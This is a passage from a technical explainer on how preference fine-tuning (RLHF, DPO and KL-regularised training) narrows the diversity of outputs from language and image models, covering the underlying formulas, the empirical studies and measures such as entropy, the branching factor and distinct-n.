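# Measuring the diversity cost of preference fine-tuning in generative models

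## What is preference fine-tuning, and what would it mean for it to cost diversity?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training generative models, the AI systems that produce text or images on request. Developers collect human judgements about which of two outputs is better, then adjust the model to make the preferred kind of output more likely. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now routine in building chat assistants, and developers of image generators use versions of it too. It generally makes outputs more useful and pleasant, but it also tends to make them more alike. Whether this is a real loss depends on what one means by diversity and what one compares the tuned model with.

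### Outputs as draws from a distribution

For any prompt (the request a user enters), a generative model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and each request draws one sample from it. A language model builds its sample out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities. For a prompt x and an output y of T tokens, that gives

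$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If someone asks a model for a joke a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, the replies are a hundred draws from one distribution, and a joke with probability 0.14 will turn up about fourteen times. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, ran a larger version of this test on ChatGPT in early 2023 and collected 1,008 jokes. After they merged jokes that differed only trivially in wording, 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008, and one pun about an award-winning scarecrow came up 140 times.

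Sampling temperature is a setting that reshapes the distribution at the moment of generation, with no further training. At each step the software raises every next-token probability q(v) to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$q_t(v) = \frac{q(v)^{1/t}}{\sum_{w} q(w)^{1/t}}$$

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Higher temperatures make it more uniform, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 1. Suppose three words could open a joke, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

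Lowering the temperature improves the quality of generated text but reduces its diversity, according to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that text can degenerate even at a temperature of 1, because the sampler occasionally picks one of the many very improbable tokens. Developers therefore often exclude these tokens. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9.

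Users of some recent commercial models cannot adjust these controls. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for customers who use the model through OpenRouter, says that the model ignores temperature and top-p settings. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message indicating that only the default temperature of 1 was available.

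### From base model to assistant

Developers of a language model first train a base model only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Its distribution covers whatever might plausibly follow the prompt in a document, and a helpful answer is one possibility among many. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When prompted to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fully fine-tuned model, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

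The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers use the same next-token method to train the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. After SFT, the model responds to a question instead of continuing it. But imitating good answers doesn't teach the model which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

Comparisons supply that information. Labellers see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. From their choices developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the difference between two scores matters:

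$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split among labellers. A gap of 2 predicts that about 88% of choices will go to the higher-scoring answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training aims to maximize

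$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, is β times the KL divergence of the tuned distribution π from a reference model, normally the SFT model. Developers include it because reward scores only approximate what people want, and maximizing them without limit produces outputs that score well but read badly. The objective's exact optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward.

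Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the model on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the output, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code, and the reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is not preference fine-tuning, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But it also makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which kind of training narrowed the distribution.

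Post-training recipes have grown. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, followed by about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one, so a clean pair of models from just before and just after preference fine-tuning may not exist. Open releases are the best source of such pairs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order, with published checkpoints from every stage.

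### How image models differ

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and teach a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step, with the prompt steering the result. Pictures for the same prompt vary because the starting noise varies, much as text varies because tokens are chosen at random. A hundred different noise patterns under the prompt "a photo of a doctor" yield a hundred different pictures. The closest equivalent of temperature is the guidance scale, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and at high settings tends to reduce their variety. For preference fine-tuning, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pictures, then adjust the network so that its finished pictures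 score higher. They can pass the gradient of the reward back through the denoising steps or treat each step as an action in reinforcement learning. A variant of DPO instead trains the network directly on people's choices between pairs of pictures.

### Four things called diversity

Researchers use the one word for several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

Per-prompt diversity is the variety among repeated answers to the same prompt, such as the answers to the hundred requests for a joke. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by drawing 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, scoring the variety within each set and averaging the scores.

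Across-prompt diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues measured it by taking one output per prompt and scoring the outputs as a set. Any model's answers will vary somewhat because the prompts differ, so the similarities that remain across subjects are what matter. Jentzsch and Kersting found an example when they asked ChatGPT for a joke about machine learning and it reused the old joke about the chicken crossing the road, with an algorithm in place of the chicken.

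Researchers can study similarity between models, a separate matter, by sending the same request to many of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported two main groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. They also turned answers to 100 open-ended prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are alike. Depending on the pair of models, the average similarity between their answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

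In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers, along with a long tail of other images that included pickpockets and glaciers. They do not dispute the concentration, but they object that Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores only with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which are close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold in the dispute, because two answers to one prompt share a topic and usually a format even when their ideas differ. More generally, a similarity score on its own, in any of the four senses, is little help in judging whether outputs are unusually alike.

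Finally, coverage is how well a model's outputs match the range of people, views or styles in some population. A hundred pictures of a doctor may differ in lighting, pose and background and still all show a man of about fifty in a white coat. Judging coverage requires an outside reference, such as the make-up of the medical profession or the spread of opinion in a survey. More variety does not always improve coverage. If 70% of a population holds one view and 30% holds the opposite, a model that splits its answers evenly is more varied than the population but misrepresents it. Tastes also vary. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 independent judgements on each pair of answers and found that raters frequently disagreed about which was better.

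A model can give diverse responses to a prompt without differing from other models, and models can differ from each other without any of them giving diverse responses. If ten models each return a single joke every time, and no two return the same one, then none has any per-prompt diversity, yet the models are entirely unlike each other. If the ten models instead draw evenly on the same hundred jokes, each has high per-prompt diversity, but there is no difference between the models.

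### Diversity cost

A diversity cost is a difference between two models under the same stated sampling conditions. Let D be a measure of diversity in one of these senses; it could be a plain count of distinct jokes or something more elaborate, such as the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct outputs. Let s stand for the sampling conditions, meaning the prompts, the number of samples, the temperature or guidance scale, and any truncation of the tail. The cost of tuning is then

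$$C = D(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}};\, s) - D(\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}};\, s)$$

For similarity between models, each side of the subtraction is a group of models instead of a single one.

By this definition, the 25 jokes do not show a diversity cost, because Jentzsch and Kersting could use ChatGPT only through its public chat page and had no earlier version to compare it with. Their result shows that ChatGPT was narrow in early 2023, but not what had narrowed it. The top 25 were all existing jokes that were easy to find on the web, and the base model may well have favoured them too. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, sampled SFT and RLHF versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1. They found the RLHF version substantially less varied on a single prompt and, by some measures, less varied across prompts. Because they compared it with the SFT model, the difference is the diversity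 cost of RLHF alone. A comparison with the base model would also include any change caused by SFT.

Sampling conditions can create an apparent loss of diversity or hide a real one. If a researcher runs the reference model at a temperature of 1 and the tuned model at 0.7, the tuned model will look narrower even if training changed nothing. Running both at the same temperature avoids this problem, but the same temperature has different effects on distributions of different shapes. Suppose tuning changes the probabilities of three possible opening words from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.98, 0.0199 and 0.0001. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the first word's probability only to about 0.87, and in a real vocabulary it would also make thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated essay on the writer Gwern's website, claims that temperature is useless after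 such training because the distribution is the same at every setting. The arithmetic does not support so strong a claim, but it does suggest that a user may be unable to recover the old variety without also getting worse text.

A loss of diversity is not necessarily harmful, because some of a base model's variety consists of failures. Suppose a base model responds to the hundred requests with 100 different outputs, of which 60 are jokes and 40 are other things, such as forum chatter and broken sentences. A tuned model returns a hundred jokes, 55 of them distinct. The number of distinct outputs has dropped from 100 to 55, but the number of distinct jokes has dropped only from 60 to 55, and the user now gets a joke every time. Lambert's example of the 2006 president is more extreme, because the tuned model lost nothing that a person asking the question would want. When a question has one right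 answer, an ideal model's responses would not vary in content.

Some losses of diversity matter but are hard to notice. Someone who asks once for a joke and gets the one about the scarecrow has no reason to complain, and *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that the sameness shows up only across a large body of outputs. It affects people who need many different answers from one model, for brainstorming or for simulating a range of survey respondents. It can also affect a whole population of users. If a hundred people each ask for one picture of a doctor, each might be satisfied even though all the pictures show much the same man.

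## Why does the training objective favour a narrow set of outputs?

RLHF and DPO train a model toward the same ideal distribution, which is very concentrated under the settings developers normally use. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore lose variety. Actual training can narrow the outputs further, and some of the narrowness comes from the preference and SFT data.

### The distribution that training aims for

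For a single prompt (so that x can be dropped from the notation), the RLHF objective is one average over the model's own outputs:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Written out in full, with Z as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, \exp(r(y')/\beta)$$

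Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. The argument is not specific to text, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses the same derivation for models that turn random noise into a finished sample in a few steps.

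Z also cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The odds between two outputs are thus the reference model's odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in reward.

### From comparison rates to rewards

How large the gaps are depends on the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share p of labellers who prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds:

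$$r(A) - r(B) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 80% of labellers prefer A, the reward gap between A and B is log 4, about 1.39. Developers fit the reward model to many comparisons at once by minimizing a loss. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss as the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all comparisons. If A wins 80 of 100 comparisons with B, the loss is smallest when the gap is log 4.

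Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combined this gap with the optimum. The tuned model's odds of giving A rather than B are the reference odds multiplied by (p/(1−p))^(1/β), where p is the probability that labellers prefer A. Suppose p is 0.8 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. With β = 1, the tuned model gives A 80% of the time, matching the labellers' preference rate. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to about a million to one, so it gives A 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1.

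The same formula gives these probabilities of A for other splits, again with equal reference probabilities:

| Labellers who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

β acts like a sampling temperature applied to whole answers instead of tokens. A β of 0.1 has the same effect as sampling from the labellers' split at a temperature of 0.1. The figures are for rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and values of β from different projects are not directly comparable.

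An 80/20 split is not an unusual amount of disagreement. Two labellers picked at random would disagree about such a pair 32% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% for HH-RLHF, the public set of human comparisons that they used. They also acknowledge that much of this disagreement may be random error. If 20% of labellers picked the worse answer because they misread it, favouring the majority corrects their mistakes, much as a vote would. If the 20% simply have different tastes, the same arithmetic all but removes the answer they like. The objective treats the two cases identically, because it receives only the comparison rate. (Whether a model should reproduce an 80/20 split of tastes is a separate question.)

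Slocum and colleagues go further and suggest that the optimal model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people had no strong preference between them. The table supports this only when β is at the low end of its usual range. A 51/49 split becomes 98/2 at β = 0.01, but close to 60/40 at β = 0.1.

Some developers discard information about disagreement before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority vote and treat the rest as noise. A pair that split labellers 80/20 then gets the same label as a unanimous one. If the model were fitted to that pair alone, widening the gap between the two outputs' rewards would always lower the loss. In practice, fitting other pairs and stopping early keep the gap finite, but its size no longer reflects how divided the labellers were.

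### Reward gaps and the reference model's habits

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used the ratio formula to work out when the optimal distribution can be diverse, which they define as giving every high-reward output a high probability. They conclude that under common settings the optimal distribution is not diverse, however good the data and the optimization.

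One reason is that the objective's optimal policy weights each output by the exponential of its reward divided by β. At β = 0.001, a value described as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal outputs more than 10^43 times as likely. Even a difference of 0.01, such as between poems scored 0.81 and 0.80, gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. A reward model is unlikely to measure the quality of poems that precisely, so error in the scores may determine which poem is favoured.

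When two outputs earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. This is normal in RL with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns the same score. If the reference model produces one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, at every value of β. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change that ratio. Tuning therefore preserves an existing imbalance among correct answers, which strictly isn't a diversity cost.

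Rewards and reference probabilities can also pull in opposite directions. Two outputs are equally likely at the optimum when

$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big)$$

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the rarer output did become the more likely one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, and the two probabilities are fairly similar at both settings. By β = 0.01, the formula makes the higher-reward output about ten billion times more likely. Lowering β therefore mainly switches the model from the output with the higher reference probability to the one with the higher reward, with a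 range in between where both remain reasonably likely. With many good outputs, each pair is equally likely at a different β, so a single β cannot generally balance them all.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examined the reference model's influence in the most favourable case, where β = 1 and the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Even then, the tuned model matches the labellers' preferences only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer A but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time. The tuned model's odds of giving A are 4 × (1/9), so it gives A about 31% of the time. If the reference model almost never gives A, the tuned model will almost never give it either. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme preference collapse, because one side's preferences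 have almost no effect on the tuned model.

To see how often the extreme case arises, they drew two responses per prompt and compared the probabilities that a reference model based on Llama-2-7B assigned to them. For most prompts, nearly all the probability fell on one response of the pair, although the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one. However, a model can word the same opinion in many ways, and the opinion's probability is the sum over all those wordings, so the odds between two exact texts can differ from the odds between the opinions they express. The experiment therefore shows that the reference model strongly affects which text the objective favours, but not that the model ignores minority views as often as the text-level odds might suggest.

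### Does the KL penalty protect diversity?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the model cannot collapse. It proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum, because the exponential factor is never zero. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak because a nonzero probability can be tiny. In the 80/20 case with β = 0.1, a user would see answer B about once in a million requests.

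A penalty still preserves more diversity than no penalty. Xiao and colleagues point out that maximizing reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, so a 51/49 preference becomes a 100/0 split. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the split is about 60/40. As β grows without limit, the optimum approaches the reference model, which eliminates both the loss of diversity and the benefit of tuning.

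Between those extremes, a stronger penalty doesn't always mean more variety. The penalty has two parts, which Slocum and colleagues separate in order to control them independently:

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

H is entropy, which is higher when probability is more spread out, so this part favours variety. The other part favours outputs to which the reference model already assigns high probability. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1%, but 80% of labellers prefer B. At β ≈ 0.3, the optimum gives each answer half the time. Lowering β to 0.1 takes B to 99.99%. Raising β from 0.3 to 1 takes A back to about 96%, so a stronger penalty reduces diversity here because the reference model is itself narrow.

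The evidence from trained models is mixed. In Xiao and colleagues' standard RLHF runs on Llama-2-7B, entropy rose from 0.92 to 1.05 as β rose from 0.1 to 1, but Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty did not increase per-prompt diversity.

Some researchers think the narrowing comes from the direction of the KL divergence. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's outputs. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, so it heavily penalises the tuned model for dropping any output that the reference model produces. Lambert describes the usual intuition that forward KL makes a model cover all the peaks of a target distribution, while reverse KL allows it to concentrate on one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) both argue that reverse KL causes the loss of diversity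 in models trained to reason.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition comes from fitting a restricted shape to a complicated target. A single bell curve cannot match a distribution with two peaks, so it either covers one peak or stretches across both, depending on the direction of the divergence. A model flexible enough to match both peaks can bring the divergence to zero in either direction, and it reaches the same target both ways. On this view, whether the model produces both peaks depends mainly on whether the target has them.

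They also show that a forward KL penalty changes the target. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards still leave the reference model's odds unchanged, so forward KL does nothing for a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives. Unequal rewards have a milder effect than under reverse KL. In the 80/20 case with β = 0.1, the formula gives A about 96.5% of the time and B about 3.5%. That is far from the labellers' split, but B now turns up about once in 29 answers instead of once in a million. At β = 0.01 its share falls to about 0.4%. Switching to forward KL can therefore help a good deal at a given β, but it does not guarantee a diverse optimum.

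The direction of the KL penalty can also matter in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL in training a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics. Reverse KL gave better results, and the paper suggests this was because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for the task.

### Training as it is run

The formulas for the optimum assume that the network can represent the ideal distribution and that training finds it. Real models may satisfy neither assumption.

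*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that cannot reach the ideal optimum. With pass-or-fail rewards and a small β, the ideal model passes every check while otherwise staying as close as possible to the reference model. A real network may have to trade variety against reliability, and a small β strongly favours reliability. At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point in success offsets 0.01/0.001 = 10 units of KL divergence. Narrowing from N equally likely correct answers to one adds log N units, so that gain would offset dropping all but one of about 22,000 correct answers, all of which the ideal model would keep. This also lends some support to the intuition about reverse KL, because a network that cannot match the target is in the same position as the single bell curve.

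Training can also lose variety that the objective gives it no reason to lose. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward maximization without a KL penalty. They replaced the language model with a simple table that holds one adjustable score per outcome, converted the scores into probabilities, and assumed smooth training with no sampling noise. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

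$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger p. As long as the advantage is positive, its lead grows.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 50%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. Under these dynamics, when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the two correct answers have reached about 82% and 17%. The first is now almost 5 times as likely as the second, up from 1.5 times, although any mixture of the two would have earned the same reward. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 1.5.

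A KL penalty adds a term to the gradient, and in the simplified setting of Sinha and colleagues this term pulls the odds back towards those of the optimum derived above. They therefore overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable and say that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the penalty more accurately, as a force that opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. The feedback also requires some outcomes to be worse than others, because if every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change.

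Their experiments suggest that the feedback is strong even so. In one, they trained a model to move across a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each output relative to others in the same group, and added an entropy bonus. The model still ended up in the same region most of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues found something similar in a language model, this time with a KL penalty. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either digit equally as long as the format was right. According to their analysis, the ideal optimum keeps the starting model's odds between the two digits. Yet in all but one of the standard runs, across a range of β values, the model ended up giving only one digit. In most of those runs it was 1, which the starting model favoured. The few runs that settled on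 2 are particularly hard to explain by the optimum, because it never reverses the starting model's preference when rewards are equal. A feedback loop like the one Sinha and colleagues describe, set off by chance in early samples, would account for both outcomes.

For image models, the optimum is a less direct guide to training. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) explains that developers usually penalize changes to the individual steps that turn noise into a picture. This controls the KL divergence between the distributions of finished pictures only indirectly, and it can penalize changes to the steps that leave the range of finished pictures unchanged.

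### Narrowness in the data

Even perfect optimization would reproduce any bias in the labellers' choices. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias and connect with established findings in cognitive psychology. They tested this on preference datasets, using a base model's probabilities to measure how typical a text is. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), annotators tended to favour responses to which base models assigned higher probability, even among responses matched for correctness.

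The ratio formula shows why even a slight bias of this kind could matter. Suppose the learned reward equals true quality plus a small multiple, α, of the log-probability under the reference model. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp(r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta)$$

Fine-tuning preserves the reference model's odds between two equally good answers unless there is typicality bias, which raises those odds to a power greater than one. If the reference model favours one answer by 10 to 1 and β is 0.1, an α of 0.05 turns the odds into about 32 to 1, and an α of 0.2 turns them into 1,000 to 1. Typicality bias can therefore amplify an imbalance inherited from the reference model, by an amount that depends on the size of α relative to β.

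Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity would collapse even with a reward model that predicted labellers' choices perfectly and so shared their bias. This follows from the formula if α is large enough relative to β. It's less clear how much of the measured preference is for familiarity itself. One of two equally correct responses may be clearer or better organized, and a base model may also assign it a higher probability. Some of what looks like typicality bias could therefore be a preference for good writing.

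Disagreement among labellers can also favour unremarkable answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that when labellers' preferences conflict, an idealized Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that critics have long said favours bland options. An answer that most people find acceptable can outrank one that many love and many dislike, and the exponential then magnifies the difference in their scores.

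SFT works differently, because the model learns to imitate a set of answers instead of maximizing a score. Skobelev and colleagues examined whether this narrows a model by itself. They measured collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, and proved that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where p is the distribution that produced the training answers, q is the model and C is the collision probability. SFT reduces the divergence on the right, so a model that learns its data well enough must end up about as varied as the data.

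They tested this by fine-tuning four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model matched more often than two people's answers did, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as often in three of the four models. After fine-tuning on enough survey data, the typical ratio was close to 1 for all four. They repeated the experiment on human solutions to programming problems, measuring similarity between programs instead of exact matches. Some models started out more varied than the human programmers and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

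A narrow set of examples will produce a narrow model, although imitation is not inherently narrowing. If developers take their demonstrations from a few writers with one house style, or from another chatbot, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model will approach the limited variety of that source. The SFT model usually becomes the reference for preference fine-tuning. Outputs with equal rewards then keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference, and a strong KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to it.

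## What do entropy, text-overlap measures and the Vendi score measure?

Researchers must choose a diversity measure D before they can calculate a diversity cost. The measures below use only the model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns to them, so they need no reference set of human texts or pictures. They can give conflicting results for the same two models because some respond to wording, some to meaning, and some only to how evenly probability is spread.

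### Entropy and the branching factor

For a single prompt, the entropy of the model's distribution over whole outputs is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The exponential of entropy is an effective number of outputs, meaning the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy. A model that tells two jokes equally often has an effective number of 2. If it tells one joke 90% of the time and the other 10%, the effective number drops to 1.38.

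Nobody can compute this sum directly for a language model, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Counting repeats in a sample doesn't help much. If 100 sampled stories are all different, the effective number of stories in the sample is 100, whether the model could write a thousand stories or a billion.

Token-level entropy is easier. After any given opening, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the entropy of that one step is a manageable sum. Adding up the steps, averaged over the openings that the model itself produces, gives the entropy of the whole output:

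$$H(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[ H(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \right]$$

Measuring variety at a single step can mislead, though. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compares two imaginary models with two-token outputs. In the first, two options are equally likely at each step. In the second, four options are equally likely for the first token, which then determines the second. Both models have four equally likely outputs, but measuring only the second step would suggest that the second model has no variety.

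Yang and colleagues summarize the whole output with the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(\pi)}{N}\right)$$

The effective number of outputs is B to the power N, where B is the branching factor and N is the number of tokens. Even a small branching factor can therefore allow many outputs. At 1.2 choices per token, a 100-token answer has more than 80 million effective versions, although many of them may differ only in phrasing.

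To estimate B, Yang and colleagues drew 50 outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they summed the exact step entropies. For long ones, they used the negative log-probability of the sampled text, which they prove approaches that sum, per token, as the text gets longer. Small samples tend to give estimates that are too low. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimated entropy kept rising as the sample size increased from 4 to 64, and they advise treating absolute values as lower bounds. An extreme case shows why. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% evenly over a million alternatives. Its entropy is about 0.19, nearly all of it due to the rare answers. Sixteen samples will miss all the rare answers 85% of the time, and an estimate from log-probabilities will then be 0.01.

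The branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, in both base and tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model's own opening with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. A model can therefore have a lower average just because it writes longer answers, so a fair comparison uses the same stretch of output from both models.

The value also depends on the tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer cut the same texts into half as many tokens, B would be squared. Yang and colleagues divide the base model's value by the tuned model's, since the two share a tokenizer, rather than comparing raw values across model families. Halving the number of tokens would square this ratio too, turning 2 into 4, so it isn't quite independent of the tokenizer, though they describe it that way. The ratio is reliable for deciding which of two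 related models is more concentrated, but less so for comparing the size of the drop between families.

The branching factor also doesn't measure differences in meaning. An even choice between two synonyms counts as much as an even choice between yes and no. Nor does it reliably track variety of wording. Yang and colleagues compared it with the share of distinct word sequences in sampled texts and found that, depending on the model and task, the correlation was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent.

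### Overlap in wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of distinct n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. The two answers "time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain eight words, of which five are distinct, so distinct-1 is 0.625. They contain six pairs of consecutive words, of which four are distinct, so distinct-2 is about 0.67.

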